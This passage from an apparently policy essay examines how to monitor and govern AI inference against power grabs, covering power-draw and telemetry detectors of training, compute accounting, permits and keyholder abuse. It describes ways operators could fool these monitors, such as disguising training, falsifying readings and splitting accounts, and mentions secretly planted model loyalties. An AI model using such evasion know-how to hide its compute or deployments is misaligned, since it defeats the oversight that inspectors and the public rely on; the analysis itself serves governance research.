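The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would count operations directly, but nobody has built the hardware. An inspector could instead put a meter on the electricity supply, outside the operator's control. The meter would read the total energy:

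energy used = operations × energy per operation + overhead

Overhead is the energy the chip uses for everything except calculation. The energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, and found values from 1.10 to 2.19 trillionths of a joule, even within a single number format. The same meter reading could therefore correspond to amounts of computing that differ by almost a factor of two.

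They then calculated how much undeclared work a determined operator could hide. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the work the chip could do in the same period at the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because the chip works faster in some formats than in others. A real operator might not reach this upper limit, although the team reached 0.41 in its own test. If inspectors could re-run the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed, the limit would fall to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the overhead would reduce it to 0.059. But no method available today lets inspectors observe the clock speed reliably.

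Even the lowest limit could let an operator hide a large deployment. If it applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim, the operator could hide as much computing as 5,900 of those chips do at full speed. The 10,000 copies in the earlier worked example need only 200 chips.

Keyholders also can't work out how many copies are running from the amount of computing unless they know the model. The same 200 H100s could instead run roughly 60,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K2.6. A fine-tuned version performs the same operations as the original, so even an exact count would not show whether a model was neutral or favoured the government.

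To identify the weights, keyholders would need hardware that could check them. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the second processor could encrypt a model's weights so that only chosen chips could decrypt and run them. Keyholders would then know where an approved model could run. The encryption would not help with weights people had already downloaded.

### Telling training from inference

Most research on monitoring chips is about the narrower question of whether a chip is training a model. Only training changes the model's weights, and calculating the changes takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. In a large run, thousands of chips go through the training cycle together, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second.

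In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to detect AI training. They collected these once a second from nine types of chip, during 867 runs of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work such as scientific simulation. In almost half of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, recognised training without access to weights, data or code, including on types of chip missing from its examples. But a chip's owner could falsify the readings, so the method depends on tamper-proof hardware that doesn't exist yet.

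An inspector's own sensor would avoid that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 jobs unrelated to AI, and 680 recordings of disguised training. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. They tested only one chip, and inspectors would need physical access to each machine they monitored.

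A meter on the power supply to a whole data centre would be less intrusive. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power use that training produces. Operators keep their power measurements confidential, so the team simulated them, and nobody has checked the inference part of the simulation against a real data centre. The method detects this pattern whatever causes it, and inference on large batches of documents or fine-tuning that the rules allow may produce a similar one.

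*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that flags any activity other than permitted work. Kimpson built it from recordings of the current that an H200 drew while reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. An alarm means that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may or may not be training. Inspectors would have to record every kind of permitted work beforehand, and Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million weights.

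| Study | Data | Main result | False alarms | When the operator tries to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 3.06% | 43–87% detected in the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 recordings from one H200 | 97% of ordinary recordings classified correctly, for models the classifier had not met | 3% errors of all kinds | 48–88% detected in the hardest case, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
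| Kimpson and colleagues, data-centre power | Simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% of training detected | 1% | As few as 27% of traces detected, but at least 87% of training runs within a day |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 | At least 99.9% of training detected, including all 188 hidden episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | Can miss hidden training if the operator corrupts the reference recordings |

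These methods could help to enforce a training gate, although all of them become less reliable when an operator tries to disguise what it is running. However, the most effective disguise in the data-centre study nearly doubled the computing needed to train a small model to the same standard.

False alarms could take up a lot of inspectors' time. At a rate of 3.06 per cent, in any half-minute about 3,000 chips in a 100,000-chip data centre doing only inference would look as if they were training. Inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips over longer periods. Kimpson's single alarm in 8.8 hours is not good evidence of a lower rate, because only 0.475 of those hours were inference. The detector raised no alarm in that time, which was too short to rule out a rate of six an hour for each chip.

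### Why the computation does not reveal its purpose

Suppose a bank runs 10,000 agents to check transactions for fraud, and a group of plotters runs 10,000 copies of the same model to read private messages and pick out likely opponents. Both deployments load the same weights and perform the same kinds of multiplication. Under the earlier assumptions, each needs about 700 H100s, and they draw about the same power. They differ in the text they process, which reaches the chip as numbers.

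Classifiers can recognise training because a chip cannot train a model without the extra work of changing its weights, but using a model to plot a seizure of power requires no extra work of that kind. If two jobs produce the same distribution of measurements, any test that flags 90 per cent of one will flag 90 per cent of the other, however many examples its designers collect.

Measurements might still give clues to a deployment's purpose. Kimpson found that reading prompts and generating text load a chip differently, so a meter might show that a deployment read far more than it wrote. This would fit mass surveillance, but also a law firm reviewing contracts. A jump from 1,000 to 10,000 copies of a model in a day could likewise come from preparations for a coup or from a product launch.

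Very detailed measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers reconstructed users' text from signs of which parts of a model were active. A meter that could do this would intrude on users' privacy by reading their conversations. Even the text might not show whether a use was legitimate, because a firm hired by an army to find flaws in its network could give the model almost the same instructions as a military faction that wanted to break into it.

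Plots are also rare. Suppose a test caught 99 per cent of plots and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest deployments. If one large deployment in 10,000 served a plot, the test would raise about 100 false alarms for every plot it caught.

### Declaring work and checking it

Keyholders could instead require operators to declare what their chips were doing, and then check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes what this would involve for an agreement between states. Inspectors would have to confirm that the operator had produced the declared models and outputs in the way it claimed, and that these complied with the rules. They would also have to confirm that known data centres had done no undeclared work and that there were no hidden ones.

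Inspectors could check declared work by running some of it again. For inference, the operator would keep a record of each request, including the model, input, settings and output. Inspectors would choose requests at random and repeat them on chips that both sides trusted. If the output matched, the declared model could have produced it from that input. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe computing facilities that rival states both trust as "a tall order".

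Two honest runs of the same computation may not give exactly the same result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the chip is handling at the time. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues therefore consider a simple comparison of outputs insufficient (*Hawkeye*, 2026).

According to *DiFR* (2025), software that fixes the order of the calculations makes the results repeatable if the model, software and chip stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) proposes that operators record details such as how many requests the chip processed together at each step, so that inspectors can reproduce the output exactly. An exact match would also help confirm which hardware and software the operator had used.

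Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample of the declared work. Suppose the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly used 700 of them for something else and declared false work to cover it, so that 0.7 per cent of the declared work was false. If inspectors sampled the declared work in proportion to the chips it used, about 430 samples would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The sample size depends on the share of declared work that is false, not on the data centre's total output. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, would be enough to check an operator of any size.

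An operator might also leave work out of the declarations altogether. To detect this, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which inspectors compare the work they have verified with the total capacity of the chips:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

The data centre in the example has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Running ten thousand copies on 700 chips would use 504,000 chip-hours, or 0.7 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.3 per cent to rule out a hidden deployment of that size. A training run of 10^26 FLOP is much easier to rule out. It would occupy 16,000 of the chips for ten weeks, so it could not be hidden even if 10 per cent of the chip-hours were unaccounted for.

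Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, so a deployment on 700 chips would probably fall outside their scheme. They acknowledge that a small deployment might be dangerous. They think security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between chips, might allow checks on smaller deployments, but neither is ready. Inspectors who want to monitor a deployed model have to know about every copy, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely.

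If these methods worked, inspectors could confirm which model had run, how much computing it had used and whether the operator had applied a required safeguard, such as a filter on certain requests. They could also test or read a sample of the text. These checks could expose plotters who described the surveillance of opponents as customer service, but not those who described the task accurately and lied only about their reason for it, because rerunning a request gives the same answer whatever the motive.

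Evidence of a motive is more likely to come from people than from chips. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and work by intelligence agencies, but they doubt that these would be reliable for small deployments, which need few people. This is a serious weakness when the concern is that AI lets plotters manage without human accomplices.

### Finding out who controls the copies

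To enforce a limit on the number of copies each party may run, keyholders would have to add up all the copies that party controls. Baker and colleagues treat chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, but inspectors can't identify that entity by measuring the chips. A chip with suitable hardware could prove roughly where it was, for example by how quickly it answered trusted servers, and governments could keep a register of chip owners. But an owner may rent a chip to another company, which may use it to serve thousands of customers.

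Because copies of a finished model can work separately, one party could also spread them across several cloud companies, data centres and accounts with little loss. If the limit were 1,000 copies, twenty accounts with 500 copies each would all comply and look like ordinary customers. Conversely, a software firm that ran 10,000 copies for thousands of small clients might look like a single powerful user.

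Rahman and Tajdari cite Seferis and Fist's argument that regulators could detect a training run divided between cloud companies if each company could recognise training on its own chips. This would not help with inference, because each company would correctly report that its customer was running a model, as many other customers do.

Know-your-customer rules could fill part of the gap. Banks must already check who their customers are and who owns or controls the companies that open accounts. Similar rules could require cloud companies to identify the people behind each large account and ask what they want the computing for. Cloud companies would also have to report heavy use to a body that could add up the totals across providers, because no single company could see all of a customer's accounts. Rahman and Tajdari quote a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues that describes cloud companies as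 potential "record keepers, verifiers, and, in some cases, even enforcers".

These rules would give keyholders a name for each deployment and investigators a record to follow. If lying about a deployment's purpose were an offence, prosecutors might also find that easier to prove than a plot to seize power. But plotters could use front companies to hide who controlled an account, as criminals do in banking, and people with their own chips would have no cloud company to check them.

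Outsiders such as terrorist groups would face the greatest obstacle, because they would usually have to rent chips to run many copies. A government ministry would easily pass an identity check, and a president using its account to find disloyal officials would look much like a minister using it to process tax returns. The head of an AI company might face no check, because the company would be both the supplier and the customer. Keyholders could attribute the copies to the company, but to find out who ordered them they would need internal records that the executive might control.

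## What covering inference would cost in reach and intrusion

Keyholders can't tell from the chips what a deployment is for, so a rule on inference needs some other trigger for deciding which deployments to examine. The trigger could be the amount of computation a party uses in a year, the number of chips it holds, or the share of an AI developer's chips that it uses internally. Keyholders could also read the content of any work above a certain size. A low trigger would put thousands of ordinary businesses under review, while a high one would miss deployments large enough to matter.

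### Four possible triggers

A limit on yearly computation would treat training and inference alike, so nobody could escape it by shifting computation from one to the other. If the limit were 6 × 10^24 FLOP, it would apply to anyone running the 10,000 copies in the earlier example. Cloud companies could do some of the counting without new hardware. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for these companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of the limit. Keyholders would learn how much AI each party used, which might be useful to its competitors, but nothing about the work itself.

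A yearly limit would not stop a short burst. Someone with 100,000 H100s could run 1.5 million copies for two days and use only 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and two days could be enough for the decisive part of a coup. If keyholders set a daily limit at the same average rate, this burst would exceed it in about ten minutes, but many companies would also exceed it on a busy day. A yearly limit is better suited to catching slow projects, such as mass surveillance or secret weapons research.

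A trigger based on how many chips a party holds for several months would be easier to apply, because governments could register the chips. Baker and colleagues say it may be practical to raise the threshold of their verification scheme from thousands of chips to hundreds of thousands. The revoked American executive order contained a similar rule. According to Ansari, it required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and had fast network links. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s. Keyholders would learn from the register who had chips and roughly where, and customers would probably notice nothing.

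Deciding who holds a chip is difficult. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and that much of Google's own capacity is not available to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Counting only owners might leave OpenAI and Anthropic off the register, while counting users would require cloud companies to disclose their contracts. Either way, a company already over the limit for ordinary reasons would have nothing new to report when an executive reassigned 700 chips.

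A limit on the share of a developer's chips that it uses internally is aimed at that executive. Refusing permission would slow the company's own projects without cutting off its customers. But even one per cent of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 255,000 copies, and the allowance would grow whenever a developer bought more chips. Companies would also dispute what counts as internal, since staff tools, research experiments and work for a subsidiary could all qualify.

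Outsiders would struggle to check the percentage. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because it is unclear how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers and other uses. Even if inspectors knew that DeepMind was using 100,000 H100-equivalents on an internal project, they could only place the share between 4 and 10 per cent. Keyholders would need the company's own records, which would reveal how much it was spending on research.

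Reading the content of large deployments is the only option that directly shows what people ask the AI to do. It could expose a ministry that told its AI agents to list officials who had criticised the president. It would miss plotters who gave the model innocent-looking pieces of a larger task. It would be very intrusive, because the text would include medical notes, legal advice and private messages.

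The volume of text is another obstacle. Ten thousand copies writing 50 tokens a second produce 43 billion tokens a day. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens, so reading one token in 10,000 would take 27 people. Keyholders would have to use AI for most of the reading. If all the world's AI chips were generating text, reading 1 per cent of it would take about 1 per cent of those chips, or roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, which would make the review itself one of the largest AI deployments in the world.

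| Trigger | What it would cover | What it would miss | What keyholders would learn | Effect on service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per party per year | Sustained use of any kind, including training | Short bursts, and parties that divide their accounts | The size of each party's AI use | None until a party reaches the limit, when work could stop |
| Chips held for several months | Large data centres and long rentals | Changes of purpose within an existing stock | Who has chips, and where | Little, apart from delays to expansion |
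| Share of a developer's chips used internally | Large secret projects at AI companies | Small internal projects, governments and users of open weights | How the company divides its computing power | Little for customers, but possible delays to research |
| Content above a certain size | Openly stated illegitimate tasks | Disguised or divided tasks | Users' questions, documents and messages | Little if reviewers read samples later, long delays if they read first |

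Content inspection could be a second step after one of the other triggers. Keyholders would then read text only when a deployment's size did not match its owner's explanation. Fewer people would lose their privacy, but any plot that raised no suspicion at the first step would go undetected.

### How many deployments keyholders would have to review

For a trigger based on chips, the world's stock limits how many parties can exceed it at one time:

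maximum number of parties = chip stock ÷ trigger

*Largest AI Data Center*, an analysis by Epoch AI, puts the stock at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. The table applies this figure to three triggers, assuming that each party holds just enough chips to exceed the trigger and that a screening test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest deployments. The last column uses the earlier assumptions about the model and 30 per cent utilisation.

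| Trigger, in H100-equivalents | Most parties that could exceed it | False alarms in one round of review | Copies someone could run at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 28,900 | 289 | About 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,020 | 20 | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 202 | 2 | 1.5 million |

Suppose one of the 28,900 deployments above the lowest trigger is illegitimate. Even if the test always detects it, reviewers would also face about 290 false alarms. At the highest trigger there would be only two false alarms, but the illegitimate deployment would almost certainly be too small to reach the trigger, so no one would review it.

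A few hundred alarms might be manageable for a government that took the threat seriously. If reviews happened every month and each alarm took an investigator two weeks, the government would need about 145 investigators. Honest organisations would bear the greater burden. If errors were independent from month to month, each organisation would have an 11 per cent chance of at least one false accusation in a year, and about 3,300 would be falsely accused. Investigators who had cleared hundreds of innocent firms might also become careless with the next alarm.

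The real number of chip owners above each trigger is probably much smaller than the maximum. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If their share has stayed the same, the remaining 5.9 million H100-equivalents could supply at most 58 other owners with 100,000 each, or about 8,400 with 700 each. This concentration makes it practical to register owners, but it doesn't reduce the number of deployments as much, because one cloud company may serve thousands of customers who each use more than 700 chips.

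Renting also lets different parties use the same chips at different times. If using 700 chips for one month triggered review, up to about 346,000 parties could trigger it over a year, twelve times as many as could at any one time. Keyholders could avoid this by requiring a longer period, but a plotter who needed the chips for only a few weeks would then escape review.

A fixed trigger would cover more deployments every year as computing power grows. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If it tripled again, the maximum number of parties above 700 H100-equivalents would rise to about 87,000. Keyholders could hold that maximum at 200 by raising the highest trigger to 300,000 H100-equivalents, but each party could then run 4.5 million copies of the same model without permission. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale use by today's leading chips because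 computing power now typical of data centres may later be common in consumer hardware.

### Permits for running services

Keyholders could not approve inference one request at a time. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long, the 10,000 copies in the example produce 500 answers a second, or 43 million a day. At one minute per request, reviewing this one deployment would take 90,000 people working eight hours a day. A program could review requests faster, but it would only apply conditions the keyholders had written beforehand. Every answer would also have to wait for messages from several parties, so a failed connection to one of them could stop the service.

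A permit lets the keyholders decide once for a longer period, like the expiring licences that Petrie and colleagues propose for training runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, describes a licence that specifies a model, a computing budget, a policy and how long the licence is valid. The model must be able to run without contacting the authority that signed the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes similar licences to limit training, warns that users might try to forge them.

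If permits lasted three months, the 202 largest parties would require about 800 decisions a year. The 28,900 parties above the lowest trigger would require about 115,000, or more than 460 every working day. Keyholders could examine the 202 closely, but if they had to cover all 28,900, they would have to renew most permits automatically.

The permit would need to limit how fast the holder uses compute as well as the total. A three-month budget for 10,000 copies is about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could use in less than 15 hours. Without a limit on chips or copies, the holder could save the compute permitted for a steady service and use it all in one burst.

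Renewal would let keyholders make repeated decisions about a model that already exists, which a training gate does not. They could ask why a deployment had grown, whether its owner had changed, or what had happened since the last permit. This would help against slow projects such as replacing a civil service or building weapons in secret. It would do little against plotters who already had a valid permit and needed only a few days, because a chip's owner could block an order to stop before the permit expired.

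Keyholders would also do more immediate harm by wrongly refusing to renew a running service than by wrongly refusing a training run, because refusing a training run delays a model that nobody uses yet. Refusing to renew a service could interrupt a hospital's records, a bank's fraud checks or a government's benefit payments. The operator may have no replacement ready, particularly if the staff who once did the work have left.

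Keyholders might refuse for their own advantage. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a related system in which chips stop working unless the participating states sign an update before the current rules expire, for example after three months. A state could withhold its signature until the others made concessions. If it had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, it could shut down everyone else's and keep using its own.

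Their remedy is to require all the states to agree on new rules but let a majority extend the old ones. This prevents one state from forcing concessions by refusing to extend the rules, although two of three states could still combine against the third. If a single state could extend the old rules, it might publicly agree to stricter ones and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

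The same trade-off applies to permits. If a permit needs signatures from k of n keyholders, the number who must refuse in order to block it is:

n − k + 1

With five keyholders and four required signatures, any two can shut down a service by refusing to renew its permit. If one signature were enough, all five would have to refuse, but a plotter would need only one friendly keyholder to keep a permit. Aarne and Petrie mention the one-signature version as a protection against abuse, because states would have to agree before they could disable anyone's chips.

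Keyholders could reduce the conflict by using different rules for new permits and renewals. They might require four signatures to start or enlarge a deployment, but only two to continue one of the same size. Honest services would be less likely to lose their permits, and a plotter could not expand without wide consent. These rules would still favour anyone who already had a large permit, including the head of an AI company who wanted to repurpose existing capacity.

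Refusal need not mean an immediate shutdown either. Ansari notes that Anthropic's published policy is to slow access for customers who break its rules, then suspend it, and finally end it. Keyholders could likewise reduce a deployment in stages and give the operator time to appeal, but this would give a plotter the same time to finish seizing power.

Even an organisation that ran a model on its own computers would depend on the keyholders. *DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for distributed inference, argues that a locally hosted model loses independence if it needs foreign authentication, keys held by someone else or a control service that may be unavailable. It recommends that institutions record such dependencies, including signing keys, and their ability to work offline. A public hospital would have such a dependency if its permit required a foreign government's signature, however secure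 its building was.

### What existing controls can do

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari assessed twenty tools for governing inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, he found that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. It includes token counts, customer accounts, usage limits, output filters and procedures for suspending a customer. He rated a tool "currently deployable" if at least one of the four companies runs the underlying technology, which may still fall short of what a regulator would need.

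Ansari then asked how well each tool would work against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, each at three levels of resources. Users with few resources were the easiest to control, and thirteen of the twenty tools were adequate against them. Six were adequate against users with moderate resources, and three against those with the most.

Seventeen of the twenty were inadequate against a state that deployed a model itself, and the other three gave only partial protection. A state can run the model on its own computers, where a cloud company's meters, filters and account rules don't apply. The three that helped were usage limits, secure hardware that proves what software ran, and cryptographic signatures on a model's reasoning and its requests to use other software. A highly capable state might compromise the keys behind the last two. The partial rating for usage limits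 seems generous. Ansari's reason is that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at scale, but a government with enough chips might not.

Control over other deployers was also weak. Only the secure hardware and the signatures remained adequate against deployers with moderate resources, and none of the four companies offered the hardware proof through its ordinary AI service. Executives of AI companies are deployers of their own models, so this weakness applies to them too. The familiar controls constrain the people who run the system less than they constrain customers, whom the company can already disconnect.

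Ansari assigned all the ratings himself, so these results depend heavily on his judgement. A second person checked his ratings of how ready the technology was for seven of the twenty tools, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more cautiously. The check did not cover his ratings of the tools against different adversaries, including the finding about states. That finding has a simple explanation and is probably broadly right, but another assessor might arrive at different counts.

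Ansari concludes that controls on inference should complement controls on hardware. A permit built into the chip could reach a government's own data centre, which an account rule cannot. For that to work, states would have to accept locks on their own chips and find the chips that lacked them. Epoch AI's dataset of data centres covers only about 26 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents). An inspectorate would have better access than Epoch AI, but it would still have many chips to find.

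### Keyholders as a source of danger

People who could permit or stop everyday uses of AI would hold great power themselves. They could approve a governing party's campaign tools and delay those of its opponents, or threaten to shut down a newspaper's systems. If ministries and armies depended on AI, control of the permits could become a means of seizing power. A leader who gained control of the people issuing permits would no longer have to pressure many companies.

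A training gate carries a milder version of this danger. Corrupt keyholders could protect an incumbent by refusing to approve its rivals' training runs, but existing models would keep working and open weights would remain available. With inference permits, corrupt keyholders could take away tools that people were already using to resist them.

Supporters of wider control can reply that dividing the keys makes abuse difficult. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring consent from several states, restricting the locks to specialised AI chips, exempting personal devices, and writing limits into national laws or constitutions. They would also guarantee the baseline of licence-free computing that Petrie and colleagues propose, which a government's critics could keep using whatever the keyholders decided.

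These protections only partly answer the objection. Several states might share an interest in suppressing the same movement, and a constitution offers little protection once a leader has captured the courts. The baseline of computing that keyholders can't block would also be available to plotters. A baseline of 700 chips would let anyone run the 10,000 copies, while a baseline of sixteen would let an opposition party use the model for research and legal work but not to counter a government's mass propaganda.

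Aarne and Petrie describe a less coercive arrangement in which chips prove how their owners have used them but don't block anything, and states respond to violations by other means. Owners would know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand. This would remove the keyholders' switch, although a government could still punish owners for refusing. Baker and colleagues advise caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

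Another reply is that a system with several keyholders and limited reporting could be better than secret monitoring by one government. Aarne and Petrie think states would adopt such a system only if they believed AI was about as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that those states would impose some kind of oversight anyway. This reply is convincing if a government is already preparing broad controls, but it doesn't justify introducing them where nobody else is preparing them.

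Whether inference permits would reduce the total risk depends on a comparison that nobody can yet make with evidence:

permits reduce the risk if p × d > c

Here p is the chance of a successful power grab without permits, d is the share of those power grabs that permits would prevent, and c is the added chance that someone uses the permit system to seize power. If p is 10 per cent, a figure Davidson calls "very made up", and we guess that permits would prevent a fifth of the cases, then c must be below 2 percentage points for permits to reduce the overall risk. A fifth may be optimistic, since permits work best against outsiders, who are the least likely to succeed.

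The danger from keyholders also varies with the trigger. Keyholders who registered 202 large chip holders would gain little influence over ordinary life. If they issued permits to 28,900 organisations, they would gain influence over much of the economy, and reading those organisations' text would add a surveillance system. Baker and colleagues say leaving out small-scale use could be seen as an advantage, because it limits government overreach.

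### Legal and privacy objections

Before collecting any of this information, governments would need to decide who would hold it and what the holders could do with it. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) ask how the public could trust the people who check the chips, how they would keep the data secure, and whether showing it to a government would violate personal privacy or expose trade secrets. Their article is about training and predates the revocation of the American executive order.

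For training, Bernabei and colleagues recommend collecting very little information. Software on the chip could record samples of a model's weights, or whether a run had passed a threshold, without copying the training data. Keyholders could apply the same principle to inference by counting operations without reading the text. But the text is the best evidence of what a deployment is for, so keyholders would lose the information they most need.

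Ansari compares monitoring people's individual requests to surveillance of their communications. He says it is unresolved whether existing privacy laws, including the European Union's, would allow monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement. Secure hardware could in principle check compliance with a rule without showing anyone the text, but no legal framework yet requires companies to prove compliance in a way that protects privacy.

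AI companies already hold much of this information. They count tokens for billing and keep some content to look for abuse. Ansari reports that OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, although some customers can arrange for it to keep no content. Google keeps such records for 90 days in its standard service and 60 days for certain advanced models. Passing the token counts to keyholders would go only a little beyond present practice, but giving them the content would go much further, because customers who accept a company's terms haven't agreed to let several governments read it.

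Keyholders could require a court order before anyone read the content, and could record every search. These safeguards would protect most users, and judges already weigh similar requests in criminal investigations. They would work less well in an executive coup, where the leader might control the investigators and appoint the judges. The leader could use the system against opponents and make sure nobody applied for an order against the leader's own office.

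Companies might also resist in court. Bernabei and colleagues cite the FBI's demand that Apple help open a suspect's iPhone after the 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California. Apple challenged the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court could hear the case. That left open whether the government could force a company to help in this way. Bernabei and colleagues expect some resistance to checks on chips even if the checks don't collect private information.

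They also see signs that companies might cooperate. The largest American developers had made voluntary safety commitments, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for an international body to verify the use of computing power. That cooperation concerned the companies' own models and chips. Consent to inspect a training run would not cover the documents of a company's customers, who might object even if the company did not.

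International rules also raise questions of jurisdiction. Ansari points out that a person in one country may send a request to a company based in a second, which processes it in a third on chips from a manufacturer in a fourth. Each government might claim authority over the same request, and their privacy laws might conflict. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI commission accused the American executive order of reinforcing American dominance by slowing development elsewhere. Countries that build few chips or models would have even more reason to fear permits that others controlled.

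Some of those countries might still prefer rules on inference to a training gate. Ansari cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggesting that only a minority of countries have the computing facilities to govern training, while many others can influence only how companies deploy AI within their borders. A training gate would leave these countries almost no say. They could license large deployments to protect their own institutions, but a ruler could use the same licensing rules to decide which newspapers and parties had access to AI.

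## Rules on how approved models are used

Keyholders could avoid licensing thousands of ordinary businesses by focusing on the few companies that need permission to train frontier models. They could approve a run only if the developer accepted terms for how it would use the finished model. If the developer broke those terms, they could punish it when it next applied.

### Conditions on a training run

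Keyholders could limit how many copies of the model the developer runs for its own purposes, or what it uses them for. They could require the developer to log what its staff ask the model to do, or to give other institutions the same abilities its staff have. They could also require outside audits of the model for secret loyalties.

The keyholders have the most leverage before the run ends. If licences expire during training, as Petrie and colleagues propose, keyholders could withhold the renewal until auditors had started work and outsiders were receiving the logs. Afterwards they can only refuse the next run. A developer that weighs costs and benefits will keep to the terms if:

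r × L > G

Here r is the chance that the keyholders discover a breach before the next application, L is what the developer loses if they refuse that application, and G is what it gains from the breach. If a refusal would cost $10 billion and the keyholders had an even chance of discovering the breach, the expected loss would be $5 billion. That would deter a developer from dropping the logs to save a few million dollars, but not an executive who expected to control the government before the next application, because nobody could then impose the loss.

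Even for an ordinary company, a short refusal may do little harm. Anthropic chose to postpone the main training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It continued smaller research in the meantime, which will make up for some of the delay. A refusal would do more harm if it lasted longer and rivals kept training, but its effect would gradually weaken as better training methods let the company reach the same ability below the threshold.

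Refusing to approve a training run has no effect on people who don't need another one, such as an executive whose current model is already good enough or a ministry that uses open weights.

An audit for secret loyalties suits this arrangement better than the other terms do. A compromised model can pass its loyalty to its successor, so keyholders have good reason to require an audit of the current model before they license the next one. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the model's internals, its training data, its training code and the change history of that code, because planting a loyalty may require unusual techniques that would show up there.

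It also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and storing it in several safe places. Outsiders could then check that the model in use was the one they had audited. But companies often fine-tune their models, and each legitimate update would produce a new fingerprint and raise the question of whether to repeat the audit.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a limit on internal use. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an authority could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. The wait would slow a company that was secretly using each model to build a stronger one, but it would not stop an executive from using the new model to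 plan a coup.

Amodei also wants authorities to be able to stop a company from training a model or using it internally if the risk to society is unacceptable. Regulators could then act without waiting for the next application, but they would still have to find out about the misuse and be able to stop chips that the company controls.

### Models that refuse to help

Forethought proposes four further safeguards that apply while people are using a model. One is to train models to refuse to help with a coup. Developers already write model specs, which are documents that describe how a model should behave, and train models to follow them. Forethought would add rules against breaking the law, getting around a company's security and planting secret loyalties. Secret loyalties need their own rule because planting them may not be illegal.

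These rules would address the mass use of existing models, which a training gate does not restrict. If every copy of a model refused illegal orders, a leader who replaced 5,000 officials with AI would face some of the resistance that the officials might have offered. But a model may not recognise a plot from a single conversation. Some steps towards a coup look like lawful lobbying, and people also look for flaws in military software in order to fix them.

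The head of a company could remove this safeguard without anyone else's help unless other people controlled access to the weights. Model versions without the normal restrictions already exist, such as the ones AISI used in its hacking tests. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use such versions, or never training them. But almost any fine-tuning could produce one, and research staff routinely fine-tune models.

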